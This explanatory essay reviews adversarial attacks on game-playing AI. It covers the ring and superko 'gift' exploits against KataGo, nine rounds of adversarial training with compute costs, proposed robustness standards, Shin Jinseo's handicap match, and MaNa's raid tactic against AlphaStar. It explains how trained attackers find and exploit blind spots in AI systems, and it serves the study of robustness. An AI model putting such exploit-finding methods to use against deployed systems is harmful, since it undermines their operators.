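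The original adversary had never trained against a transformer, but it still won 2.5% of its games against one that used 512 visits. The transformer plays well below its best at 512 visits, but this adversary loses even to human novices. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11, so the size of a 19×19 board can't be the whole explanation either.

*Vision transformer* concludes that convolution is not the root cause. The experiment shows that a strong program can have this weakness without a convolutional network, but not that both kinds of network make the mistake in the same way. Tseng and colleagues also accept that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might judge rings correctly. Wu's theory could still be true in a weaker form, in which convolution makes the shortcut easy to learn but other networks can learn a similar one because they too train on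 very few rings.

The loss to Li also hints that the training matters more than the type of network. Earlier Go programs had trouble with the flying dagger too, and KataGo's developers added specially constructed positions to its training to address this. The transformer was trained without those positions, and the weakness seems to have come back. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause of the trouble with rings, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never need to explore them.

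A later experiment complicates both conclusions. In 2025, Ju, Wu (not KataGo's developer) and colleagues introduced ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They compared a ten-block ResTNet with a purely convolutional network of the same depth. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong human amateurs instead of self-play.

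The first test used 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had played KataGo. Each network had to predict who would own the points at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the truth, so a confident wrong answer gives an error of 4 and a guess of 0 gives an error of 1. The convolutional network's average error was 2.58. The hybrid network, ResTNet, averaged 1.07, which is much lower but still no better than guessing 0 every time.

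In the second test, each network played the cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions, taken from those games after a ring had formed. The adversary succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% of games against ResTNet. ResTNet also predicted the outcome of ladders more accurately (80% compared with 59%), which suggests that attention helps with long patterns in general.

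The design of the network seems to affect how badly it misjudges rings. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against ResTNet, so it is unknown whether ResTNet would hold up better against an adapted attack than the vision transformer did. The vision transformer also held up well against the original adversary, and lost most of its games only after the attack was adapted.

The convolutional network in this comparison had learned from human games, and its error of 2.58 means that it was often confidently wrong about rings. Self-play therefore can't be necessary for the mistake. Human games and self-play games both contain very few large rings, so a shortage of examples fits the results better than self-play alone. However, this ten-block network is much weaker than KataGo and may have other reasons for misreading a difficult fight.

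KataGo moved to transformers in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, switched to the strongest new network and reported fewer misreads in complicated fights, but it did not mention circular groups. According to KataGo's training site in September 2026, training with the new networks was going well, but they were probably not yet as strong as they should be.

Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks on cyclic groups. Even a good result would be hard to interpret, because KataGo's developers began adding positions with cyclic groups to its training well before the switch. Unless they have removed those positions, any improvement could come from them rather than from the transformer. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train a transformer and a convolutional network of similar strength on the same games, then train a new adversary against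 each.

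## Can the weakness be trained away?

Training can remove particular versions of the ring attack, but so far it has not removed the weakness behind them. David Wu has trained KataGo on ring positions since December 2022, and a team of researchers has separately trained it against one attacker after another. The resulting programs beat the attacks they had trained on, but in every published test a newly trained attacker found another version that worked, though often less reliably than the original.

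### Starting games from ring positions

Wu's method changes only where some of KataGo's training games begin. From December 2022, 0.08% of games started from handwritten positions that imitated the cyclic adversary's strategy, instead of from an empty board. KataGo then played both sides as usual and learned from whether the ring survived. Wu later added more positions, including some that online players had found, according to FAR AI's summary *Beyond the Board*. The share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

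Two months in, Wu commented under the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* that the network's predictions had shifted dramatically in many of these positions. In RobertJasiek's forum thread, he explained that most of the improvement was in positions close to the final capture. The network first learns to recognise a ring that is about to be captured. Searches that start a few moves earlier can then reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, so they return better estimates, and the next network learns from those. Repeating this process extends correct evaluation to earlier positions. Until it had extended far enough back, Wu expected KataGo to be "probably still quite exploitable" by anyone who made the ring's capture unavoidable long before carrying it out.

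The original adversary soon stopped working. The research team's page *Early adversarial training* reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%). After further training against this network, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. It still built a ring, but near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

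### What would count as success?

No Go program can be expected to win every game, so Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for a successful defence.

A program is human-robust if opponents cannot lead it into game-losing blunders that a human would not make. The precise definition involves a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and chooses when a human of ordinary skill takes over from the program. The program fails if the human would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result, without hindsight. The observer is needed because the human might not know when to step in. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner's tendency to capture stones that are already dead, which can spoil an attack by accident.

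Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an attacker that beats the program at a chosen rate while using no more computation per move than the program does. Experiments can give only an upper bound, since an attack that takes less computation to train may exist. For a 50% win rate, this amount cannot exceed the computation used to train the program, because repeating that training would produce an equal opponent.

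Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues also increase the program's search against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the attacker than against the copy, the program is bad at correcting the mistakes the attacker exploits.

Go should be a favourable setting for meeting these standards. The programs already play far better than people on average, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Playing well and resisting attack don't fundamentally conflict, since a perfect player would do both. People can also teach a novice to stop the ring attack by explaining how it works.

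### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues first attacked the strongest KataGo network from December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. They started one attacker from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet build rings, hoping it would find a different attack, and it did. It won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, although the team estimates that this network needs only 64 visits to be superhuman. Training the attacker took about 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

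The attack exploits positional superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones on the board. Suppose KataGo has a single stone beside an attacker's group that is effectively dead. KataGo needlessly adds a second stone next to the first, and the attacker captures both. Capturing the stone that took them would return the board to its position before KataGo added the second stone, so the rule forbids it. KataGo has to play somewhere else first, and the attacker uses the extra turn to complete a second eye, which brings the group to life.

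*Positional adversarial training*, the team's page of annotated games, describes one game in which KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo first offers two stones at move 206, when accepting them would gain the attacker little, and repeats the offer several times. Meanwhile, the attacker makes one eye for its group at the top. When KataGo offers the stones again at move 344, the group comes alive. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

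Wu offered an explanation in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*. The network's raw outputs in these positions did not change when he switched to a different superko rule. The network therefore does not seem to take the rule into account here, even though one of its inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. The same shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where the stones are usually played in a different order and the gift does no harm. Wu's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless and never learned the rare exception.

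The mistake takes only two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring. Pelrine won with the gift attack when KataGo used a single visit. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so the ring training did not cause this blind spot.

### Larger rings

Rings still worked against the December 2023 network. Another retrained attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left the attacker fewer ways to win. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack by hand at 512 visits.

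In February 2024 Wu added positions from both of these attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then further trained the attacker built against the May 2023 network, this time against the May 2024 network. The attacker learned to build a bigger, more oblong ring and won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

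| KataGo network | Extra training for the ring attacker (V100 days) | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before ring training | 2,223, from scratch | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The attackers' win rates rise again after May 2023, but KataGo was not necessarily getting worse at defending rings. Each attacker had a different training schedule, and luck plays a large part in what an attacker finds. The large-ring attacker also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker trained against that network. The network was apparently already vulnerable to large rings, and the earlier attacker had settled on a narrower attack. Pelrine also found the large ring easier,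 beating the December 2023 network with it at 4,096 visits after only two failed attempts.

A human would defend against all these attacks in the same way, by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could do this virtually every time, so KataGo fails even the weakest version of their human-robustness standard.

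In his comment under *Beyond the Board*, Wu points to the number of possible ring fights to explain why training on some rings helps so little with others. The ring may be large or small, with a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may also be racing to capture stones outside it. Each of these details can change the right move, and they combine into an enormous number of cases. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces them constantly. KataGo seems unable to apply much of what it has learned from them to rings, and it has too few ring games to learn rings separately. An attacker needs to find only one case that KataGo gets wrong.

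### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If one round of training leaves KataGo vulnerable to other cyclic attacks, an obvious response is to keep finding new attacks and training against them until none are left. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting with the June 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest attacker until its results levelled off, then trained the attacker against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo.

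This defence was much more intensive than Wu's. KataGo played the attacker in 18% of its training games and played itself in the rest, to preserve its general strength. Because KataGo learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the attacker, the games against the attacker supplied about a tenth of the training data. In earlier trials, KataGo often became much weaker in ordinary play when that share was raised to at least a fifth, and learned more slowly when it was lowered to a twentieth.

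In each round, KataGo at 256 visits was soon winning more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker. It rarely reached 100%, even though these attackers play badly in general, and it was still easy to beat when it used almost no search. The final program also beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. Its training data still included games from all those rounds, which probably kept it from forgetting the older attacks.

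The new attacks always involved another ring. In the second round, the attacker built a very large group inside the ring. In the fourth to sixth rounds, it claimed territory first and let KataGo invade, so that KataGo closed the ring by cutting off part of that territory. The ninth attacker used a tiny diamond of four stones, which KataGo surrounded with a square.

No version of KataGo trained against this ninth attacker, which served as a test of the final program. The attacker won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, despite never having faced more than 512 visits in training. It also beats the versions of KataGo from earlier rounds in which the attackers did poorly. Those attackers therefore probably did poorly because their training had stalled, not because KataGo was briefly secure.

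The ninth attacker had learned from the whole contest, which an outsider could not do, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more that never saw the intermediate versions of KataGo. They named one after atari, the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. It leads KataGo to build a ring containing bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. A bamboo joint is normally secure, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The attacker surrounds the ring and then threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects the joint, which uses up one of the ring's last liberties, and the attacker captures the whole ring. KataGo could have escaped by capturing one of the attacker's stones in atari instead.

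This attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the final program, won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. *Iterated adversarial training*, the team's page on the experiment, gives win rates for the second outside attacker of 91.5% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. That attacker begins the game by passing several times. When it plays Black, KataGo could pass in reply and win immediately on komi, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. The team thinks that if they had changed the setting before training, the attacker would have found a different ring.

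The nine rounds therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it searches a lot. The original adversary usually beat the undefended network even at 10 million visits, while neither outside attacker did well against the defended network at 4,096 visits. More training might have changed that, since the original adversary also stalled before suddenly improving, and the 42% result shows that a ring attack on the final program can work at high search.

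The defence also made the program weaker. With both sides using 4,096 visits, the final program lost 66% of its games to the KataGo network it started from, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Some of this drop may have come from the team switching off several of KataGo's usual training features to keep the experiment simple.

### What attack and defence cost

Across the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 V100 days, 18 times the 282 used to train KataGo to defend itself. In the fourth round, KataGo learned its defence in 8 V100 days, and the attacker needed 1,195 to overcome it. About a third of the attacker's compute in that round went on a badly chosen training schedule, so a more careful experiment might find a smaller ratio, although training the attackers took more compute in every round.

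A defender can train only against attacks it already has, and in this experiment the defending side had to find them itself. Training the eight attackers that KataGo practised against took 4,109 V100 days. The defensive training took another 282, so the attackers accounted for about 94% of the defender's total of 4,391. KataGo still lost to the next attacker after this training.

An outsider needs only one attack that works. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits took 1,401 V100 days to train, including the early training it inherited. Wu's additions in February 2024 blocked two attacks, but the large-ring attacker then needed only 293 more V100 days of training, less than 1% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it beat. The share is 9% if everything it inherited from earlier attackers is included. Once an attack has been published, people can also learn it from the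 games, as Pelrine did, without training anything.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage. This seems right when the program uses moderate search, but the case is weaker when it searches heavily. The only attacker that beat their final program at 65,536 visits took 7,337 V100 days to train, including its earlier versions, or 26% of the computation used to train the program itself. It had also trained against every intermediate version of KataGo. An outsider might need more computation, or less with a lucky start.

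More search alone does not solve the problem either. It works well against the gift attack and the two outside attackers. But KataGo needs more search to beat the strongest ring attackers than to beat a copy of itself, so it also falls short on inference-compute robustness.

### Proposed remedies

KataGo needs so little compute to learn to stop a known attack that Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, so they call for faster ways to produce many different ones. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which changes the numbers inside the network directly instead of searching for a real sequence of moves that causes the same failure. This might avoid much of the computation needed to train attackers. But they did not test it on Go, and a change inside the network may not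 correspond to any position that could arise on a board.

Another proposal is to let the program keep learning while someone attacks it. A frozen copy of KataGo keeps making the same mistakes while an attacker studies it, but a program that updated itself after suspicious losses would be harder to study. This could protect a program that people can reach only through a server. It would protect KataGo much less, since anyone can download a copy, freeze it and train an attacker in private.

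The team also suggests replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a varied population of strategies or aim directly for an equilibrium. Their vision transformer was still exploitable, so changing the type of network is not enough on its own.

### KataGo since 2024

The known additions to KataGo's training are positions modelled on the original adversary, positions that online players found, and positions that Wu added in February 2024 from the gift attacker and the ring attacker of that time. There is no public record of whether he has since added the larger rings. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the release notes for its May 2026 version, does not mention rings or adversarial training. Neither do the updates on KataGo's training site or the release notes for earlier versions, back to July 2024. But the site's updates didn't mention them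 in 2023 and early 2024 either, when Wu was adding ring positions and discussing them on Discord and Reddit, so he may well have continued.

In October 2025 KataGo gained an experimental option for game analysis that addresses blind spots in general. If the user steps forward through a line until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, and then steps back, the search retains the result and is more likely to find the move from the earlier position. This helps users who already suspect a mistake. The option is off by default and leaves the network itself unchanged.

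The networks have also grown. Tseng and colleagues attacked the last strong network of its size but did not test the larger series that KataGo introduced in May 2024, because their software needed extra work to run it. In April 2026 KataGo adopted a still larger network from outside contributors for its self-play, and that summer it began moving to transformers. No one seems to have published a new attack on any of these networks, or a defence that held up against a newly trained attacker.

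A new attacker would probably still find a ring that works, since attackers did so in 2023 and twice more against the following year's networks. How often it would win is much harder to guess. KataGo has trained for more than two years since the last test, but few of its training games may involve rings. Volunteers contributed about 133,000 training games in one week in the summer of 2026. If the original share of 0.08% still applied, only about 106 of those games started from a ring position. At 0.3%, it would be about 400.

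KataGo's published ratings can't show whether training removes the weakness. The site calculates them from more than two million games and pairs each network with a variety of opponents to reduce rock-paper-scissors effects, but those opponents are all KataGo networks. These networks rarely try to build rings, so a weakness to rings would barely affect the ratings.

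## Are Go programs still superhuman?

Go programs are still superhuman in ordinary play. The best recent evidence is a match in July 2026, in which the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo by two games to one but needed a two-stone head start. However, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, had already used the ring attack to beat KataGo with no head start, and to beat a customised version after giving it nine stones. Whether a program that can lose this way counts as superhuman depends partly on how the word is defined.

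### Three games with a two-stone handicap

The match took place in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July. Shin placed two black stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received only half a point of komi. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap, this gave Shin an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning at the start. Such percentages are based on both sides playing like the program.

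Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards and could not compute while Shin was thinking, the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News reports in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Twenty seconds is probably more than enough for KataGo to surpass the best humans. Wang and colleagues' estimate for high-end home hardware implies up to about 55,000 visits in that time. The hardware and network in Seoul were different, but even a tenth of that figure is far more than KataGo needs.

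Shin planned to avoid fights and hold on to his lead. He thought he could last until the endgame if he was still about 13 points ahead in the middle of the first game. But KataGo's second move, the third of the game, was a rare approach to a corner, which he later said had made all his preparation useless. He played cautiously while his lead shrank. A small mistake at move 90 then forced him to try to kill a group of white stones in the centre. The attempt failed, and he eventually lost a large group of his own. The rules allowed him to resign only after losing a large group or falling at least 30 points behind.

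In the second game Shin chose the flying dagger, the complicated corner pattern that the vision transformer had misplayed against Ryan Li. Professionals have memorised long versions of it. It fills a large area while leaving the balance roughly unchanged, so KataGo has less of the board left to catch up on. KataGo still started a dangerous fight in the middle game. According to Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin thought for a while that he was losing. But he found the right moves and won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours.

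The third game had no big fight in the middle. Shin attacked at move 80, gained a large area stretching from the top of the board to the centre, and won by 11.5 points.

Headlines often left out the handicap. Seoul Shinmun's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) announced after the second game that Shin was the first human to break through KataGo's wall, and mentioned the two-stone handicap only in its summary. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also left the handicap out of its headline, and the article called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had beaten it more than three years earlier. Cheon (2026) was more careful in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calling Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, albeit with two stones.

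### Did Shin exploit a blind spot?

Shin's wins apparently involved no adversarial methods, according to Nate Morse, an American Go teacher who had analysed the games and whom Lantz asked about this in *go lives*.

The games support this. The ring attack requires a large fight, which Shin was trying to avoid. It also depends on KataGo wrongly estimating that it is far ahead, but against Shin, KataGo started far behind and failed to catch up.

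Shin did prepare for KataGo. Morse describes him as giving up part of his lead to keep the game simple, since a player who is 18 points ahead can give up one point to prevent a complicated fight. That is good strategy for anyone defending a lead against a stronger player, and it doesn't rely on KataGo making a mistake that a weaker player would avoid.

Morse also told Lantz that the obvious adversarial methods no longer work because KataGo has trained on them. The published tests don't justify that much confidence. New versions of the ring attack beat the retrained networks of 2023 and 2024, and nobody has published a test of the 2026 networks. Morse still expects KataGo to have many other exploitable patterns, and he suspects the ring became famous because it was unusually easy for people to understand.

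### How far ahead is KataGo in ordinary play?

If the 2-1 score means the two sides had roughly equal chances, KataGo is about two stones stronger than Shin under these conditions. The organisers seem to have expected a gap of about this size. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the page for an online course on the match, explains that humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms, and that the handicap and extra time were meant to make the chances about equal. But Guancha cites a widespread view before the match that even one win would be a success for Shin.

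Three games are very weak evidence about the exact margin. Morse estimates that the Chinese program FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who receive two stones. If KataGo had the same win rate against Shin, he would have a 2.8% chance of winning at least two games out of three (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If KataGo's win rate were 75%, his chance would be about 16%. The result is therefore evidence against a 90% win rate, but KataGo could still have been a clear favourite. Shin is also much stronger than most of FineArt's opponents, and he had hours to think, while they had a minute per move.

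Judging by the scores, the gap seems smaller than two stones. Shin lost about 14 points of his opening lead in the second game and only 7 in the third. If he lost 7 points in an even game, he would lose by about 7, roughly the value of komi. Morse points this out but does not believe that Shin is that close. Shin could give up points for safety because he had a lead, which he would not have in an even game.

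KataGo may also have been playing below its best for a handicap game. It has a setting that makes it play more aggressively against weaker opponents, trained on games in which one side searches more than the other. Morse believes this setting was off or turned down, although KataGo's strange opening move in the first game had made him suspect it was on. Without it, KataGo looks for moves that work against an equally strong opponent, and such an opponent would rarely give back an 18-point lead. The sponsors want to hold the match every year, and next time they may turn the setting on and let KataGo compute during Shin's turns.

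### Ke Jie on playing badly

A month after the match, Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3-0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat top programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go (Sanyan Caijing, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). The player makes messy moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly collapses. Ke called this exploiting a bug, not winning through real strength, and said it works even when the program gets a nine-stone head start. He had once said he would have little confidence against such a program even with a three-stone head start of his own.

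Ke seems to have been summarising the research on adversarial policies rather than reporting his own games. He said people had first used a very weak AI against the strong ones and then found that humans could do the same, which fits the cyclic adversary and Pelrine's wins. But the attack works because of the ring of stones. Messy play alone is not enough, since the crude strategies that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand did badly against programs using even a little search.

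Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug in 2017. This is plausible, since independent programs built on the same general design all misjudge rings. But nobody can check, because AlphaGo has never been publicly available.

Shin's and Pelrine's results against KataGo must measure different kinds of strength. Shin won slightly more than half his games when he started two stones ahead, while Pelrine won when he started nine behind. If both results measured the same kind of strength, Pelrine would be about eleven stones stronger than the best player in the world. KataGo improved between 2023 and 2026, but not nearly enough to explain this difference.

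### What should "superhuman" mean?

The post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the best Go programs are not superhuman if strong human players can reliably beat them. Its author first wrote that Go had been "un-solved", but changed the title after commenters objected that "solved" means perfect play is known.

One commenter replied that humans had only carried out a strategy that a computer had found at considerable expense. The author compared this to preparing for a chess game. Suppose someone used a computer to study the games of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, found a refutation of one of his favourite openings, and won with it. Most people would say that this person, not the computer, had beaten Carlsen. Players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and the match score is the same wherever they learned them.

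The commenter thought it would be less clear who had won if the computer could query a simulated Carlsen millions of times, which is closer to what the adversary did with KataGo. The author answered that nobody can memorise an enormous tree of winning lines, so the computer has to provide an idea that a person can learn and apply in new positions. Learning such ideas is a large part of becoming good at chess or Go.

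This view seems right about who won Pelrine's games, since he had to set up each ring himself, without computer help, against a program that kept playing elsewhere on the board. But the author conceded that Carlsen probably has no weakness that a generally weak player could exploit in the way the adversary exploits KataGo. It also wouldn't count as beating Carlsen if some absurd opening made him have a stroke and play at random. So even on this view, some wins are weak evidence of who is better at the game.

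Those who say Go programs are still superhuman use the word for ordinary play. Wang and colleagues call a program superhuman when its estimated Elo rating is above that of the best human. Morse also calls KataGo superhuman and treats its exploitable mistakes as unremarkable, because anyone who looked hard enough for Shin's mistakes would find some too. That comparison leaves out the size of the mistakes. Morse himself says that a one-point error is almost severe at Shin's level, whereas KataGo can lose by more than 80 points after missing a move that a near-beginner might find.

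The two sides mostly agree about the facts, and would make the same predictions if they knew who was playing and what that player knew. But the label alone can mislead. Someone told that no Go program is superhuman might expect Shin to have a good chance in an even match, and would probably be wrong. If told instead that KataGo is superhuman, they might have expected the 2022 network to beat Pelrine, when it would probably have lost. The ordinary-play meaning is useful for predicting results against opponents who just try to play well, and the stricter meaning for predicting results against opponents who know a weakness and aim for it.

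The post's title was a reasonable description of the programs of 2023 by the stricter standard. It is harder to apply to the KataGo of 2026 because no one has published a record of how often people can beat it.

### Why ratings cannot settle it

KataGo's published ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which rarely exploit each other's mistakes about ring-shaped groups. The ratings also don't measure the networks' strength relative to human players. The Shin match provides a direct comparison with a human, but only in ordinary play.

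Adding unrelated opponents would not be enough to fix this, because a rating still depends on which games are counted. In a reply under the LessWrong post, Tony Wang calculated that if ELF OpenGo were only as strong as the top-ranked human, the cyclic adversary's 3.5% win rate against it would imply a rating of about 3,245, within the world's top 250. By the same method, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits would put it roughly 620 points above KataGo, even though it loses to novices, including Wang.

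The same problem affects estimates of how close KataGo is to perfect play. Morse thinks a perfect player would gain less than one full stone (about 14 points) against it, partly because the best programs can barely beat each other. But we would also expect close games between programs that share the same mistakes. Morse limits his estimate to a perfect player who does not know in advance where KataGo goes wrong.

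An exact solver, a program that proves the correct result of a position, can test a Go program without a rated opponent. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) tested KataGo against one on a set of perfectly solved games and found a success rate of 90.8%. KataGo therefore fell short of perfect play in about one case in eleven, even in games simple enough for a computer to solve. Solvers cannot handle a full 19×19 game, however, and such a test would reveal the weakness to rings only if the positions included them.

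## How did human players beat AlphaStar at StarCraft II?

The best-documented way to beat AlphaStar was to raid its base repeatedly, so that it kept pulling its army back to defend instead of attacking. The Polish professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz won a game this way in January 2019, after losing five to other versions of the program. Later that year, DeepMind trained a new AlphaStar partly against agents trained only to find its weaknesses. This version won about two-thirds of its games against strong players on the public ladder, but some opponents still beat it with tactics it never adapted to.

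### Ten wins over two professionals

In its first matches, played in private in December 2018, AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5-0 and, a week later, MaNa 5-0. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019. StarCraft II has three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, and this version of AlphaStar could play only as Protoss, against Protoss, on a single map. This suited MaNa, who was among the ten strongest Protoss players according to DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019). TLO normally plays Zerg. He practised with about a hundred Protoss games and judged himself below professional level with that race, according to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back*.

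Neither man played the same opponent twice. AlphaStar was then a population of agents, and DeepMind chose a different one for each game from the mixture that the rest of the population found hardest to exploit. One relied on Disruptors, which fire slow, explosive shots, and others on large groups of Stalkers, walkers that can teleport short distances. A player who noticed a weakness in one game therefore couldn't count on finding it in the next. According to COGconnected's *A Well-Trained AI Took on StarCraft II Pros*, TLO had watched AlphaStar play and felt "extremely confident" before the match, but he could not predict an opponent that kept changing its strategy.

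AlphaStar also surprised MaNa. A poster in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) recalls him saying that he felt safe at the top of a ramp in the first game because no professional would attack up it, but AlphaStar did. The same poster thought professionals would do much better if they could study one agent's games in advance. The ten wins are little evidence on that point, because they came from a varied group of agents playing people who had never faced them.

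### The live rematch

MaNa played an eleventh game live during the January broadcast, against a new agent. The earlier agents had received information about every visible unit on the map at once. The new one had to move a camera, as people do, and saw full details only for what was on screen.

AlphaStar's early raids damaged MaNa's economy, and according to one forum poster's reading of the replay, it had a much higher income and a more valuable army than MaNa. It then sent a large force of Stalkers toward MaNa's base.

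MaNa responded by flying a couple of units into AlphaStar's base in a Warp Prism, an airborne transport. In The Escapist's account, *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision*, these units could do some damage but were no serious threat, and AlphaStar could have ignored them and gone on to attack. Instead it marched its whole army home. MaNa flew his units out of reach when the army arrived and brought them back when it set off again, and AlphaStar turned round again. He kept this up until he had built an army strong enough to win, made up largely of Immortals, which are heavily armoured walkers.

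The Escapist points out that AlphaStar could have ended the raids by leaving a few units at home, building fixed defences, or making one or two aircraft to shoot the raiders down. One forum poster noticed that it queued a second Oracle during the raids, but Oracles cannot shoot at other aircraft. It also failed to split up its Stalkers when it had the transport cornered. Meanwhile, MaNa had an Observer, an invisible scout, following AlphaStar's army, and AlphaStar did nothing about it.

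This looks like a blind spot, since a far weaker human would have left some defenders behind after the second or third raid. But it is weaker evidence than the Go results, because MaNa was one of the best players in the world and he won one game. Nobody showed that weak players could beat the same agent, as they could beat the adversary that defeated KataGo, so there is no cycle of three players in which each beats the next.

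### Was the camera to blame?

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* offered the simpler explanation that AlphaStar lost as soon as it gave up one of its superhuman advantages. However, DeepMind had already reported that agents with the camera became almost as strong as agents without it. Both kinds exceeded 7,000 on DeepMind's internal version of MMR, StarCraft II's Elo-like ladder rating. But those ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents, which may not have exploited a narrow view as MaNa did.

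The camera does weaken play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports a later test of agents that had only learned to imitate human games. They beat the game's built-in "elite" bot 96% of the time without a camera and 87% of the time with one.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers three explanations for the loss: the camera, too little training, and a flaw that the earlier agents also had. He gives the most weight to the first two. The earlier agents had controlled units all over the map very effectively, while the new one seemed to avoid dividing its forces. The new agent had also trained for only seven days, and agents with about that much training had lost 94% of their games against the ones that beat MaNa in December.

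The camera explains some parts of MaNa's win better than others. AlphaStar noticed the raids and overreacted to them, so its restricted view isn't an obvious cause. Having to look at one place at a time could have made it harder to attack and defend at once, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from building defences at home. Korzekwa finds the third explanation hard to dismiss, because agents only learn to handle tactics that other agents use against them, and nobody outside DeepMind knew whether any had tried raids like MaNa's. The ladder agents later that year trained for much longer with a camera and still showed similar failures to adapt. So the camera and the short training probably made this agent easier to beat without being the whole reason it lost.

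### How much did speed matter?

DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's ten wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react.

These averages are misleading because much of what professionals do has no effect on the game. Korzekwa checked the replays to see what the players were doing at their fastest. In the second game, MaNa's highest rate over five seconds was equivalent to 615 actions per minute. He reached it early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, without giving either any new orders. AlphaStar's peak was lower, at 495, but it came in the battle that probably decided the game, and nearly every action was a precise command to a fighting unit.

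Korzekwa then examined 15 games between human professionals. In combat they typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and he doubts that anyone exceeded 450 once irrelevant actions were excluded. In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat 14 times, and every game it won included a burst of nearly 500 or more. Korzekwa admits that deciding which actions belonged to a battle was partly subjective, but the gap is large. His conclusion that AlphaStar probably won through speed seems more convincing than DeepMind's, and DeepMind later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

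Superior control can also hide poor strategy, because an agent that wins most even battles can win games despite bad decisions about when and where to fight. MaNa used raids to avoid a battle until he had the stronger army, so AlphaStar's control was of little use.

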